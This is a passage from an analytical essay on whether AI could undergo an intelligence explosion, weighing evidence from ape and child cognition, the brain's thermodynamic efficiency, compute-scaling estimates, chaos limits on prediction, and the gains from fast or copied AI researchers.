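One way to separate the effects of brains from those of culture is to test people before they have absorbed much culture. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees at African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia. If people simply have more general intelligence, the children should have led by about the same margin on every kind of task. If people have a special gift for learning from others, the children should have led on social tasks and roughly tied with the apes on physical ones.

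The physical tasks involved hidden rewards, quantities, causes and tools. The social tasks required participants to follow someone's gaze, understand a hint about where a reward was, or copy a solution the experimenter had just shown. The table gives the share of correct responses overall and on three tasks.

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
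| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a hidden reward from its noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The overall scores fit the cultural account well, but the results on individual tasks fit it less well. The children beat the chimpanzees on three of the four causal tasks but did much worse on the one that required a stick. Herrmann and colleagues accept that the distinctive human ability may therefore be broader than social skill. It could be a general grasp of unseen causes, including other people's thoughts. Such an ability would be very useful to a scientist, and it would make the distinction between social and general intelligence less sharp.

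De Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008), in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, objected that the method handicapped the apes. The children sat with a parent, heard spoken instructions and were tested by a member of their own species, while the apes were alone, confined and facing a human. Herrmann's group replied that most of these differences would have lowered the apes' physical scores too. They argued that only the experimenter's species could explain a gap confined to social tasks, and that the one study comparing human and ape demonstrators had found no difference. They had also measured how comfortable the participants were and found the children shyer than the apes. They conceded that apes do learn from others but often prefer to solve a problem in their own way. A score of 10 percent on copying may partly reflect that preference.

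There is more reason to doubt the tie between children and chimpanzees on physical tasks. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as the apes on the tests. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports much the same for ravens. A test on which monkeys, ravens and apes score alike may be too coarse to detect differences in general ability, so the tie doesn't show that children and chimpanzees are equal.

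Age also matters, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the children had most of their growing ahead of them. *The Secret of Our Success* (2018), a review of Henrich's book on John Kay's website, mentions that adult chimpanzees score no better than young ones on measures of intelligence, whereas human adults far outscore human children. Henrich attributes the human improvement to social learning. But a child's brain also matures over those years, and a comparison with toddlers can't separate the effects of maturation from those of social learning.

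### A culture needs brains that can use it

Proponents answer that brains produce the capacity for culture. Yudkowsky imagines chimpanzees with implants that pass skills directly from one brain to another, and thinks they would probably not understand linear algebra even in a million years. He calls the relation between communication and individual intelligence "a joint causal dependency".

On this view, the gap between humans and chimpanzees can't be divided into a share due to brains and a share due to culture, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided between its width and its height. People without local knowledge starved on King William Island despite having human brains, and chimpanzees don't become engineers by living among people. The sanctuary chimpanzees in the Herrmann experiment had grown up in close contact with human carers, yet they copied a demonstrated solution only one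 time in ten. The test is imperfect because they had not been raised as children, with a language and a school, but hardly anyone expects that schooling would have made up the difference.

This counts against the repaired version of Chollet's rule, which said that a better brain adds little if body and culture stay the same. If culture is held at the human level, replacing a chimpanzee's brain with a human one brings an enormous gain. So the rule fails for the step from chimpanzee brains to human ones, even on Henrich's account of human success. It could still hold for the step from human brains to something better, but Chollet would need a separate reason to think so.

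Simulations offer some support for the idea that culture needs a minimum of individual ability. In *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning*, Taylor-Davies (2026) modelled foragers who use features such as colour and spots to learn which mushrooms are safe, and varied how many features each forager could take in. He then added two newcomers to a population of 100 foragers who learned only for themselves. One newcomer used information from its neighbours and the other didn't, and he compared how long the two lived. When foragers could take in almost nothing, learning from others brought no benefit, because the neighbours knew nothing worth learning. The benefit peaked at middling ability and shrank when foragers could take in everything and manage alone.

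Individual and social ability also seem to go together in real apes. Sumatran orangutans live more sociably in the wild than Bornean ones. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) compared the two species under similar conditions in zoos and found that the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. They take this to mean that a species with more chances to learn from others also evolves better individual learning. If so, the cultural account of human evolution predicts that individuals became cleverer as well as better informed.

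### What the growth of the brain shows

Yudkowsky also infers from the fossil record that better mental "software" made additional brain tissue more valuable to our ancestors. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses roughly 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19 percent. If further thinking brought little benefit, selection would favor using less energy, and the brain would shrink. Instead, our ancestors' brains grew over the last few million years. This resembles what economists call the Jevons paradox, in which cheaper lighting, for example, can lead people to spend more on light in total.

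He also uses the modest size of the increase to argue against models in which each further gain in intelligence takes exponentially more computing hardware, a requirement that would stop an intelligence explosion early. Modern humans evolved from *Australopithecus*, an ape-like ancestor, without a hundredfold increase in brain size, even with five million years of improvements to the software running on the brain.

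This is suggestive evidence for rising returns, but Yudkowsky admits that it yields almost no numbers. Evolution selects for surviving children, and people who are better at solving problems don't always have more of them. Von Neumann, he points out, had only one child. He also accepts that selection for larger brains can't have been strong in recent times, since Neanderthals may have had bigger brains than ours and many people today have larger than average heads, yet their mothers survived giving birth to them, so the returns may already have levelled off.

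A more serious difficulty is that culture may explain the growth. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) built a model in which a large brain is a disadvantage unless it holds enough useful knowledge. When individuals can learn accurately from others, knowledge accumulates over the generations and favours larger brains, which let still more knowledge accumulate. In the same model, a species that stops passing on knowledge reliably evolves towards smaller brains. Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, found a similar runaway process in their simulations. On these models, an extra gram of brain became more valuable because there was more to learn, so the returns that Yudkowsky attributes to better software came partly from the surrounding culture.

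A proponent can accept all of this, because the models describe a feedback loop that greatly increased intelligence. An AI would start with humanity's written knowledge, and its size would not be limited by a birth canal. But in the models the loop starts only under a narrow range of conditions, and in our ancestors it took millions of years. The models include no estimate of how fast a similar loop would run in a machine.

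### Could it happen again?

Yudkowsky himself raises the objection, in more detail than Chollet does, that the jump from chimpanzee to human might have been a one-time gain. The main change may have been that minds began to pass on what they learned. If so, a thousand people who hand down 1 percent of their knowledge could outdo 100 million who hand down nothing. But a thousand who hand down everything might not outdo 100 million who hand down 1 percent, because the first step added more than all the later ones. A machine that shared its thoughts perfectly would be improving on something people already do, so it might gain much less than our ancestors gained by starting.

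He answers partly from history. The printing press seemed to bring larger returns than speech or writing had, and he asks why that would be if the great gain came from crossing a single threshold long ago. He also thinks it unlikely that such a young species is already 99 percent of the way across every important threshold, when we can't rewrite our own mental software or do a long calculation without mistakes. But he concedes that growth records alone can hardly confirm or refute a claim about one-time gains.

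In March 2026 Chollet argued that people are already near the limit of intelligence, in posts that the economist Noah Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion. Chollet wrote that intelligence is a conversion ratio with a best possible value, so improving it is more like "making the ball rounder" than making a tower taller. Smith takes this to mean that even a perfect mind can extract only as much information as its data contain. Chollet grants that individual people aren't quite at the limit and that machines have advantages in speed and memory, but he thinks people can get most of these advantages through external tools.

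This is a better argument than the one from high IQ, and the chimpanzee reply doesn't defeat it, because a chimpanzee might be a lumpy ball and a person a nearly round one. But the argument needs evidence that people are close to the limit, and that evidence varies with the task. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Smith quotes, argue that human limitations matter less in most real-world tasks than they do in chess. They think trained people can already predict elections, for example, nearly as well as anyone could, because so much of the outcome is chance.

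In mathematics, by contrast, an AI model has disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle in 87 years, even with libraries, colleagues and eventually computers. Smith suggests that science may hold many more such openings because of "cloud laws", regularities too diffuse for one person to grasp or explain to another. His example is language. Researchers spent decades looking for its simple rules with little success, and then language models learned to write fluently without them. If such laws are common, more people and better tools won't bring a group of humans up to the level of a machine, because someone has to understand each pattern before they can share it with the others.

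AI research includes some problems that can be solved by reasoning and others that require experiments. Clifford Sosin, another writer whom Smith quotes, lists coding and mathematics among the areas where better reasoning helps most, because the problems are fairly regular and the answers are easy to check. He argues that complex systems are harder because reasoning alone produces no new facts about them. A large neural network is also a complex system, and even a very clever designer usually can't tell what it can do until it has been trained.

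## How far is the human brain from physical limits?

Chollet compares intelligence to a ball that is already nearly round, implying that there is little room for intelligence greater than ours. Proponents answer that the brain is far from the limits set by physics. How far depends on what we measure, since a brain could be close to the best possible in one respect and far from it in another.

Size is the most obvious constraint on the human brain. It has to fit in a skull and run on the food its owner eats, while a data centre can fill a field and draw on a power station. But size alone contributes little to intelligence. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computer hardware, notes in *Brain Efficiency* that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, the brain's outer layer, while people have about 20 billion.

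Architecture, meaning how the parts fit together and which methods they can run, is harder to compare. An animal has to recognise what it sees within a second or so, and neurons are slow, so brains couldn't have evolved a recognition method that takes 1,000 sequential steps. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* points out that such a method might need much less work overall.

Evolution also had to build brains out of parts that grow. In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky observes that engineers build skyscrapers and cars, yet no animal has steel bones or wheels for limbs. No series of small, useful changes leads to them. Evolution doesn't solve problems that ancestors never faced, either. The visual cortex needs light during childhood to develop properly. Yudkowsky thinks that if one child in ten had grown up in the dark, the eye might have evolved to produce simple patterns in place of light. The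 lack of an evolved solution is therefore weak evidence that a solution is impossible.

None of this tells us how much better a brain could be. For energy, at least, physics supplies a number.

### The cost of erasing a bit

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2020), Kaplan, a physicist, explained Landauer's principle, which is that erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. Before the erasure, a memory cell could hold either 0 or 1. Afterwards it is in one known state, so it has half as many possible arrangements. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total number of possible arrangements can't fall, so the surroundings must gain arrangements by taking in heat.

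Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, that is roughly 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, which would be enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second if each used the minimum energy.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods of estimating how much computing the brain does with that power. His main method starts from the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons. Each receives 0.1 to 1 signals a second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second in total. He allows 1 to 100 arithmetic operations per signal, to cover its effect on the next neuron and any learning,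 which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain on any task, given the right software, and puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ at under 10 percent.

An arithmetic operation erases several bits. Combining two 8-bit numbers into one 8-bit result destroys 8 bits, and the steps in between destroy a few more. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) rounds this to 10. At that rate, the physical limit of 7 × 10²¹ erasures would allow 700,000 times the brain's 10¹⁵ operations. Counting only one erasure per operation would give a factor of 7 million and overstate the room for improvement. With 10 erasures per operation, Carlsmith's range puts the factor between 7,000 and 70 million.

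The ratio also covers only arithmetic, but a computer must store and move information too. Carlsmith mentions a researcher whose brain simulation needed 10,000 terabytes to store its connections. The researcher didn't have that much memory, so the program recomputed the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

Carlsmith's estimate could also be too high, because it relies on counting the brain's parts. If we estimated the power of a graphics chip this way, we would multiply 20 billion transistors by a billion ticks a second and get 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The chip actually performs about 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. If counting synapses also overstates useful computing, the brain is further from the physical limit than Carlsmith's estimate implies.

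Even a correct ratio would measure only energy efficiency. A machine 700,000 times as efficient as a brain could do the same thinking on about 30 millionths of a watt, or run 700,000 copies of the same mind on 20 watts, but neither would make any individual mind think better.

### Cannell's defence of the brain

Cannell thinks the brain's energy efficiency is within a factor of ten or so of the limit for a computer of its size, because no useful computer can run at Landauer's minimum. He was arguing against a claim he attributes to Yudkowsky, that the brain is about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows.

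At that minimum, random heat flips bits so often that a switch gives the wrong output 49 percent of the time. Five times the energy cuts the error rate to 1 percent, and reliable operation takes about 50 times the minimum. Wiring makes up most of a brain's volume. Cannell treats a wire as a row of segments about a nanometre long, each needing at least the minimum energy to pass a bit along, and calculates that the brain's wiring needs between 0.1 and 1 watt. He gets a similar figure for the synapses, which he thinks multiply signals by letting through about 100,000 charged particles at a time. He puts the brain's total power at 10 watts, half the usual figure, so wiring and synapses together would need up to about a fifth of it.

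His other arguments concern trade-offs. A brain could be perhaps ten times narrower, but the same heat would then have to escape through a hundredth of the surface. It could run a million times faster, at the clock rate of a modern chip, but would then use about 10 million watts. Its slowness makes an enormous memory possible, so it is less wasteful than it looks. People recognise a scene in a dozen to a hundred steps, which he takes as a sign that the brain's circuits are about as short as they can be.

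If Cannell is right, AI that matches the brain will already have used up most of the possible improvement in hardware, so little will be left to drive an explosion. But his claim applies only to ordinary computers with the brain's power, cooling and amount of experience. It also leaves out the methods people learn and pass on, including those they use to discover physics or design AI, and these methods matter most for recursive self-improvement.

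### Thermodynamics or engineering?

The pseudonymous DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that Cannell had mistaken limits of engineering for limits of physics. A reliable bit needs more energy to hold it steady, but a machine can in principle recover nearly all of that energy when it erases the bit. Multiplying 8-bit numbers by Cannell's method takes about 6,000 electronvolts of energy, while the thermodynamic minimum for doing it digitally is about 0.3. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

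Cannell answered that every conventional computer, including the brain, loses the energy of each bit, and that machines designed to recover it may never be practical. He agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation".

Cannell's account of wiring held up less well. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports the result of a contest for the best technical arguments about his essay. One winning entry considered a 100-metre coaxial cable that receives 1 watt of signal and delivers 94 milliwatts, losing the rest as heat. By the standard formula for a noisy channel, the cable could carry 160 billion bits a second. It would then lose about 0.06 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules) per bit per millimetre, whereas Cannell had put the minimum at about 10. Steven Byrnes, another winner, rejected the model of a wire as a row of separate bits. He argued that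 the voltage in a short wire rises everywhere at practically the same moment, so no segment has to copy a bit from its neighbour. The organiser, who had once given a talk presenting Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it.

The coaxial cable example disproves a universal minimum, but it doesn't show that the wiring of a brain-sized machine could use so little energy, because a coaxial cable is vastly thicker than a nerve fibre. The disagreement is narrower for conventional chips. Cannell put the graphics chips of 2021 within a factor of 10 to 100 of their thermodynamic limit and expected them to improve less than 10-fold in practice, while Forethought cites an estimate that current chip technology could improve about 200-fold.

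Other critics accept that the brain is efficient but question whether that matters. A bird may fly further per calorie than an airliner, but the airliner gets to New York sooner. Cannell thinks a machine could run a brain-sized model on about a kilowatt, a hundred times his figure for the brain. One commenter estimates that this would cost roughly $2,000 a year, far less than a researcher's salary. Another, responding to Cannell's later essay *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, says that a superintelligence could "make a brain the size of a factory".

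Cannell's best answer is that more chips don't make one mind think faster. When he wrote, holding a brain-sized network in memory took about 1,000 graphics chips, which could run 1,000 copies of it at roughly human speed. Adding a million chips would add a million copies. This limits how fast a single mind can think, but a million extra researchers could still speed up AI research.

The strongest objection to Cannell's argument is that it seems to apply to other animals too, since a mouse's neurons work under the same physics and the same pressure to save energy. If mouse brains are also near the limit of energy efficiency, then a species can be near that limit and still be far less intelligent than humans. Something other than energy efficiency must then separate people from mice, and an AI might gain more of it than people have.

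Cannell argues separately that the brain's software is good, based largely on how closely successful AI systems have come to resemble brains. He calls this argument softer and less quantitative than the one about energy. He also says that the limit on AI is knowledge of the right algorithms, which makes the brain's physical limits a secondary issue even on his own account.

### Forethought's estimate of the room left

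In March 2025, the research organisation Forethought asked how far AI could progress before reaching effective physical limits. It measured progress in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how well the software uses it.

For software, Forethought estimated that the learning a person does while growing up takes 10²⁴ operations, and guessed that training a human-level model, which it identified with the then unreleased GPT-6, would take 10²⁹. Matching the brain's efficiency would cut training compute by five orders of magnitude. People also spend little of their lives in focused study, learn from mediocre material, and have brains produced by a blind search. Forethought thought that improving on all this could add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 15, and used roughly the midpoint as its estimate.

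| Source of progress | Orders of magnitude | How Forethought gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 12 | 5 to match human learning, then about 7 beyond it |
| Chip technology | about 6 | from 10¹³ operations per joule to a Landauer limit of 3 × 10¹⁹; only about 2 with current technology |
| Chip production on Earth | about 5 | 100 times AI's share of electricity, and 3,000 times the energy supply from solar power |
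| Chip production in space | about 9 more | capturing all the sun's output |

The total is about 23 orders of magnitude on Earth and 32 with the sun's entire energy output. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that each thousandfold increase has recently produced an improvement like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If the pattern held, software alone could produce about four more such improvements.

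Forethought presents these figures as rough estimates in a research note. The software estimate is the least certain because it depends on two guesses, one about an unreleased model and one about how well any system could learn. The chip estimate counts only bit erasures and leaves out wiring, which was Cannell's concern.

We can make the estimate more pessimistic by assuming that no software ever learns more efficiently than a brain and that chips never move beyond current technology. That leaves 5 orders of magnitude from software, 2 from chips and 5 from production on Earth. The total is still a factor of a trillion, or four more steps like those between GPT generations. But nearly half of those orders of magnitude would come from building chip factories and power plants, which takes years.

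### Bounded, therefore harmless

Chollet points out that every self-improving system meets limits. Yudkowsky agrees that even the smartest mind can't expand faster than light, and that its growth must end when it runs out of atoms and usable energy. But he rejects the conclusion that there is no reason to worry, which he calls the "bounded, therefore harmless" fallacy. Something can have limits and still be too powerful to protect against, as the finite heat of a supernova is.

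Anyone who cites a limit as reassurance has to estimate it and show that it is low. Cannell deserves credit for trying, since he names a quantity and calculates how much of it is left.

The amount of room above the human brain doesn't show how quickly AI will fill it, though proponents can mistakenly treat it as evidence of speed. Davidson and colleagues think there are twelve orders of magnitude of room, which might take a year or a century to fill. They find it fairly plausible that a rapid burst of software improvement would slow down after about three. Diminishing returns or regulation could stop progress long before it reaches physical limits.

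The gap between the human brain and physical limits also doesn't show how useful it would be to close it. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* separates the claim that AIs could improve very quickly, which it finds quite plausible, from the claim that vast numbers of brilliant AIs would produce futuristic technology within a couple of years. The second claim assumes that a shortage of able workers is the main thing holding technology back. In some tasks, the world itself limits how much extra ability can help.

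### Twelve bounces of a pinball

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. Almost everyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can beat a careful adult. Machines have played chess better than the best people since 1997. Pinball, like noughts and crosses, leaves little room for machines to outperform people. In pinball this is because nobody can predict where the ball will go after more than a few bounces between the bumpers.

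Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates this for an idealised table with three round bumpers, each 2 centimetres in radius and 5 centimetres from the others. Two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart strike a bumper at slightly different points, where the directions its surface faces differ by at least d/2 (with d in centimetres and the angle in radians). Reflection doubles this difference, so the balls leave on paths that diverge by an angle of at least d. By the time they have crossed the 5 centimetres to the next bumper, they are at least 5d apart.

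Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by at least five. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than about the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres. After 12 bounces, the uncertainty has grown by a factor of at least 5¹², or about 244 million, to at least 2.4 centimetres. Two balls that started an atom's width apart could then be far enough apart for one to hit a bumper squarely and the other to miss it.

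Intelligence helps a little. A player who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre would lose track of it after three or four bounces. Perfect engineering would let the player follow it for another eight or nine, but that would require a millionfold improvement in precision, and no further gain would be possible.

Weather is chaotic in the same way, and detailed forecasts become useless after about ten days. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, suspect that parts of human behaviour are chaotic too, because single neurons and small networks can be. If so, even a superintelligence couldn't plan a long chain of events that depended on exactly how each person would react to a remark. They allow that it might predict averages or find patterns that people have missed. They also say it is partly an open question whether the brain as a whole amplifies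 tiny uncertainties.

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence matters less over longer horizons. They cite Swedish data showing higher cognitive ability among doctors, lawyers and economists than among mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They infer that long-term leadership depends more on rules of thumb than on detailed prediction, so people assisted by narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts doubts that conclusion. It accepts that chaos makes extra intelligence less valuable, but notes that people are also bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable. It also suggests that chief executives may simply be chosen for charm.

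*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that the argument from chaos proves too much, because if chaos made long-term planning impossible, it would have stopped people from planning too. People can plan because they avoid chaotic situations or bring them under control. For example, a double pendulum swings unpredictably, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. Heninger similarly observes that professional pinball players keep the ball away from the bumpers by catching it on a flipper and repeatedly sending it up the same high-scoring ramp.

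The dispute is then about how much predictable structure people have yet to find, which chaos theory can't determine. Anyone who argues that little is left must also explain why people should expect to keep making discoveries themselves.

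## What would a machine gain from speed and copying?

Even a mind no smarter than a human's would gain a lot from running on a computer. It could think faster than a brain, and anyone with enough hardware could copy it along with everything it had learned. Bostrom listed ten advantages of this kind in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and AI Impacts reproduces the passage in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), lists six. The table groups the main ones under five headings.

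| Advantage | The limit on people | What a digital mind could do |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second | Run on processors with about 2 billion cycles a second |
| Copying | Children are born knowing nothing their parents learned | Start each copy with everything the original knew |
| Editing | Experimenting on a living brain is difficult | Try a change on a copy, and delete the copy if it fails |
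| Shared learning | Teaching a skill takes long training | Acquire the skill by exchanging files |
| Memory | People can keep four or five things in mind at once | Take in several books in seconds |

Genewein and colleagues include only advantages that grow as computers improve, so they leave out editing. They also leave out what Bostrom calls goal coordination, meaning that a "copy clan" of identical programs with one goal would never disagree about its purpose.

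Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program synchronising their databases every hour, so that each knows what all the others have learned. He adds that they would need to store their knowledge in a common format. Genewein and colleagues think identical systems could also average the adjustments that each makes to itself while learning. But they warn that a learner can't always learn to make its own decisions from a record of someone else's, partly because the record may omit what the decision-maker knew.

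Copying bears most directly on Chollet's argument. He attributes the steady pace of science partly to education, because researchers need longer training and end up in narrower fields as knowledge grows. In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky says this happens because every newborn has to "start over from scratch". If it takes 25 years to educate a researcher, a thousand researchers need 25,000 years of education between them, and the next thousand need as much again. A developer trains an AI once, and after that each copy costs only the hardware it runs on.

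Chollet replies that external tools can supply most of a machine's advantages. This is fair for storage, since an adult brain holds about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, by one estimate that Bostrom cites, and any cheap phone can store more than that. But the reply doesn't work for copying, because no tool can give a laboratory a second copy of its best researcher.

Slow communication may also have helped people. Genewein and colleagues describe an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people have to form deep models of the world and of one another because they can exchange so little information. A machine that can pass on everything may never need to form such models. Training on human writing seems to give AI systems some of these abstractions anyway, though Genewein and colleagues are unsure whether it gives them enough.

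### How much faster would it think?

A processor can run at 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times the rate of a neuron, which manages about 200. Signals in the brain travel at 120 metres a second at most, while processors can exchange signals at the speed of light. A brain therefore can't be more than about 60 centimetres wide if a signal is to cross it and return within ten milliseconds. An electronic mind with the same delay could be over 1,000 kilometres wide, about the size of a dwarf planet.

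Slow neurons also rule out methods that need a long series of steps, and Bostrom points out that many important algorithms are hard to run in any other way.

One tick of a processor does much less than one firing of a neuron, so a machine that ticks ten million times faster than neurons fire would not necessarily think ten million times faster than a person. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares allow for this in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by supposing that it takes a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one firing. With a billion operations a second, compared with a neuron's hundred firings, the machine would still be 10,000 times faster.

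But that calculation works only if every simulated neuron has its own hardware. On present chips, each circuit has to simulate many neurons in turn, so on Cannell's estimate, adding chips makes it possible to run more minds rather than faster ones.

Customers can already buy some extra speed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly at twice the price per word. An hour of output at full speed therefore costs about five times as much as an ordinary hour. This speedup is useful but far smaller than a factor of 10,000.

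### Yudkowsky's thousandfold speed-up

Chollet wrote that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky called this a startling assertion and asked readers to imagine AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster inside a virtual world. They couldn't do new experiments in physics or biology, but they could use computers running at normal speed. He guessed that AI progress might be 50 times faster.

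In one calendar year, these researchers would live through 1,000 years of working time and make 50 years of ordinary progress. Each year of ordinary progress would take them 20 years of their own time because their computers wouldn't have sped up. A training run that takes a day would seem to last almost three years, and they would have a thousandth of the usual computing power for each hour of thought. Yudkowsky expects them to adapt by running less ambitious experiments that finish sooner.

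His figure depends heavily on how well they could adapt. Suppose experiments that nobody can shorten take up 10 percent of a project and thinking takes up the rest. If the thinking goes 1,000 times faster, the project still takes just over a tenth of its original time, so progress is only about 10 times faster. For progress to be 50 times faster, the part nobody can shorten would have to be just under 2 percent of the project.

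Yudkowsky also considers the reverse case, in which researchers think at normal speed but their processors run 1,000 times faster. He expects progress to speed up at most fivefold. If both guesses are right, slow thinking limits AI research more than slow computing does, which is the opposite of Chollet's claim. However, nobody can run either experiment to test these guesses.

The proponents' case doesn't depend on the factor of 50. A tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress in a year, which is fast enough to count as an intelligence explosion. Chollet's argument rules that out only if the gain from much faster thinking is small.

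### Ten billion copies

Bostrom treats a very fast mind and a very large group of minds as different forms of superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of his chapter, he thinks they suit different tasks but could each eventually produce the other. For now, only modest gains in speed are available, so the number of copies matters more.

Genewein and colleagues estimate how quickly the number of AI copies the world can run could grow. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, spending on AI hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms let the same hardware do about three times as much. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year in effective compute. If that continued for a decade, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion. The world could then run ten billion copies of an AI for every copy it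 can run today, which is more than the number of people alive.

The estimate of ten billion copies assumes that people will want to run models that need no more computing power than today's. If the models needed 1,000 times as much, there would be only ten million copies. The estimate also assumes that the new computing power goes into running copies, but AI companies may prefer to use much of it for research or for generating training data.

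The assumption about spending is the least plausible. Growth of 2.5-fold a year for ten years multiplies spending by about 9,500. Even if the world now spent only $100 billion a year on AI hardware, it would have to spend more than $950 trillion a year by the end, several times the world's annual economic output.

Genewein and colleagues also give an estimate that leaves out growth in spending. Better hardware and algorithms would cut the cost of a fixed piece of AI work at least fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in a decade. Computing that costs $1 billion today would then cost just under $1,000. This is a much safer basis for the argument, and it still allows a million copies for every one that runs now. Both trends would have to last, though, and a million copies of a mediocre researcher might not discover very much.

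### Copying Ava

It is also uncertain how much a million copies of one good researcher would discover. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who defended the possibility of an intelligence explosion in a paper with Tom Davidson, assumed that the number of AI researchers would grow in proportion to effective compute. A commenter objected that running two AI systems isn't like hiring two people, because each person brings new ideas, training and experience.

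Kirk-Giannini replied with a thought experiment about Ava, a talented researcher at a leading AI company. Suppose the company can either make some number of copies of Ava or hire that many engineers. The copies arrive with no new ideas, but like other people, they can retrain and think of some. New engineers come from a limited pool of talent, so the more the company hires, the further they fall short of Ava on average. He concluded that research effort would grow roughly in proportion to the number of copies.

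The commenter agreed about the first few copies, but argued that a large software company staffed entirely by copies of Ava would be "a literal groupthink factory" with all her biases and blind spots. In the commenter's view, scientific progress owes a lot to fierce disagreement between people who think differently.

The gain from copying depends on what the copies do. If 1,000 Avas each fix a different fault in a program, their shared background hardly matters, and they may well fix nearly 1,000 faults. If they all judge whether the same research direction is promising, they will tend to make the same mistake.

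*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) uses a standard statistical formula for the second case. A group of N agents is worth N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ (rho) measures how closely their answers agree, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for identical ones. If ρ is 0.2 for copies of Ava, ten of them are worth 3.6 independent judges and 1,000 are worth just under five, which is the limit for any number of copies. A thousand people with a ρ of 0.02 would be worth about 48.

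Bertalanič and Fortuna tested groups of up to 30 copies of the same small language model, letting them revise their answers after reading one another's. On hard multiple-choice questions, the copies agreed almost completely even before seeing the others' answers, and 30 of them gave about as much variety as 1.2 independent agents. Reading one another's answers made the copies more alike on arithmetic word problems, where 30 copies that revised alone were worth about six independent agents, but 30 that read the others' answers were worth only about 1.8. Of the changes tested, only mixing different models removed the limit on variety.

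Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) also found that diversity helped. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, two different agents did at least as well as 16 identical ones. Both research teams mainly used small models far weaker than today's best, so the exact numbers may not apply to stronger models, but the underlying problem probably does, since identical training produces similar mistakes.

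A developer could copy several different models instead of only Ava, or give copies of one model different training. As Genewein and colleagues point out, an AI can become a specialist by replaying many lifetimes' worth of recorded experience, and its developer can then make as many copies as needed. Such variety answers part of the groupthink objection, but somebody has to know which differences are useful.

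### What happens when developers add agents?

Yudkowsky's own evidence suggests that adding more people is a poor substitute for ability. In the chess game Kasparov versus the World, Garry Kasparov, then the best player alive, beat thousands of opponents who discussed their moves in an online forum under the guidance of four chess masters. Yudkowsky blames human speech, which is a slow and very inefficient way to connect brains. AI agents can exchange far more information, but they usually do so by writing messages that other agents have to read.

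That reading grows faster than the number of agents. Ten agents that all talk to one another form 45 pairs, while 1,000 form 499,500. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the amount of text agents process grows with the square of their number, and that performance rises at first and then falls as agents are added. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), most models completed more tasks in total with 20 agents than with 10, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency fell from 99.8 to 73.2 percent.

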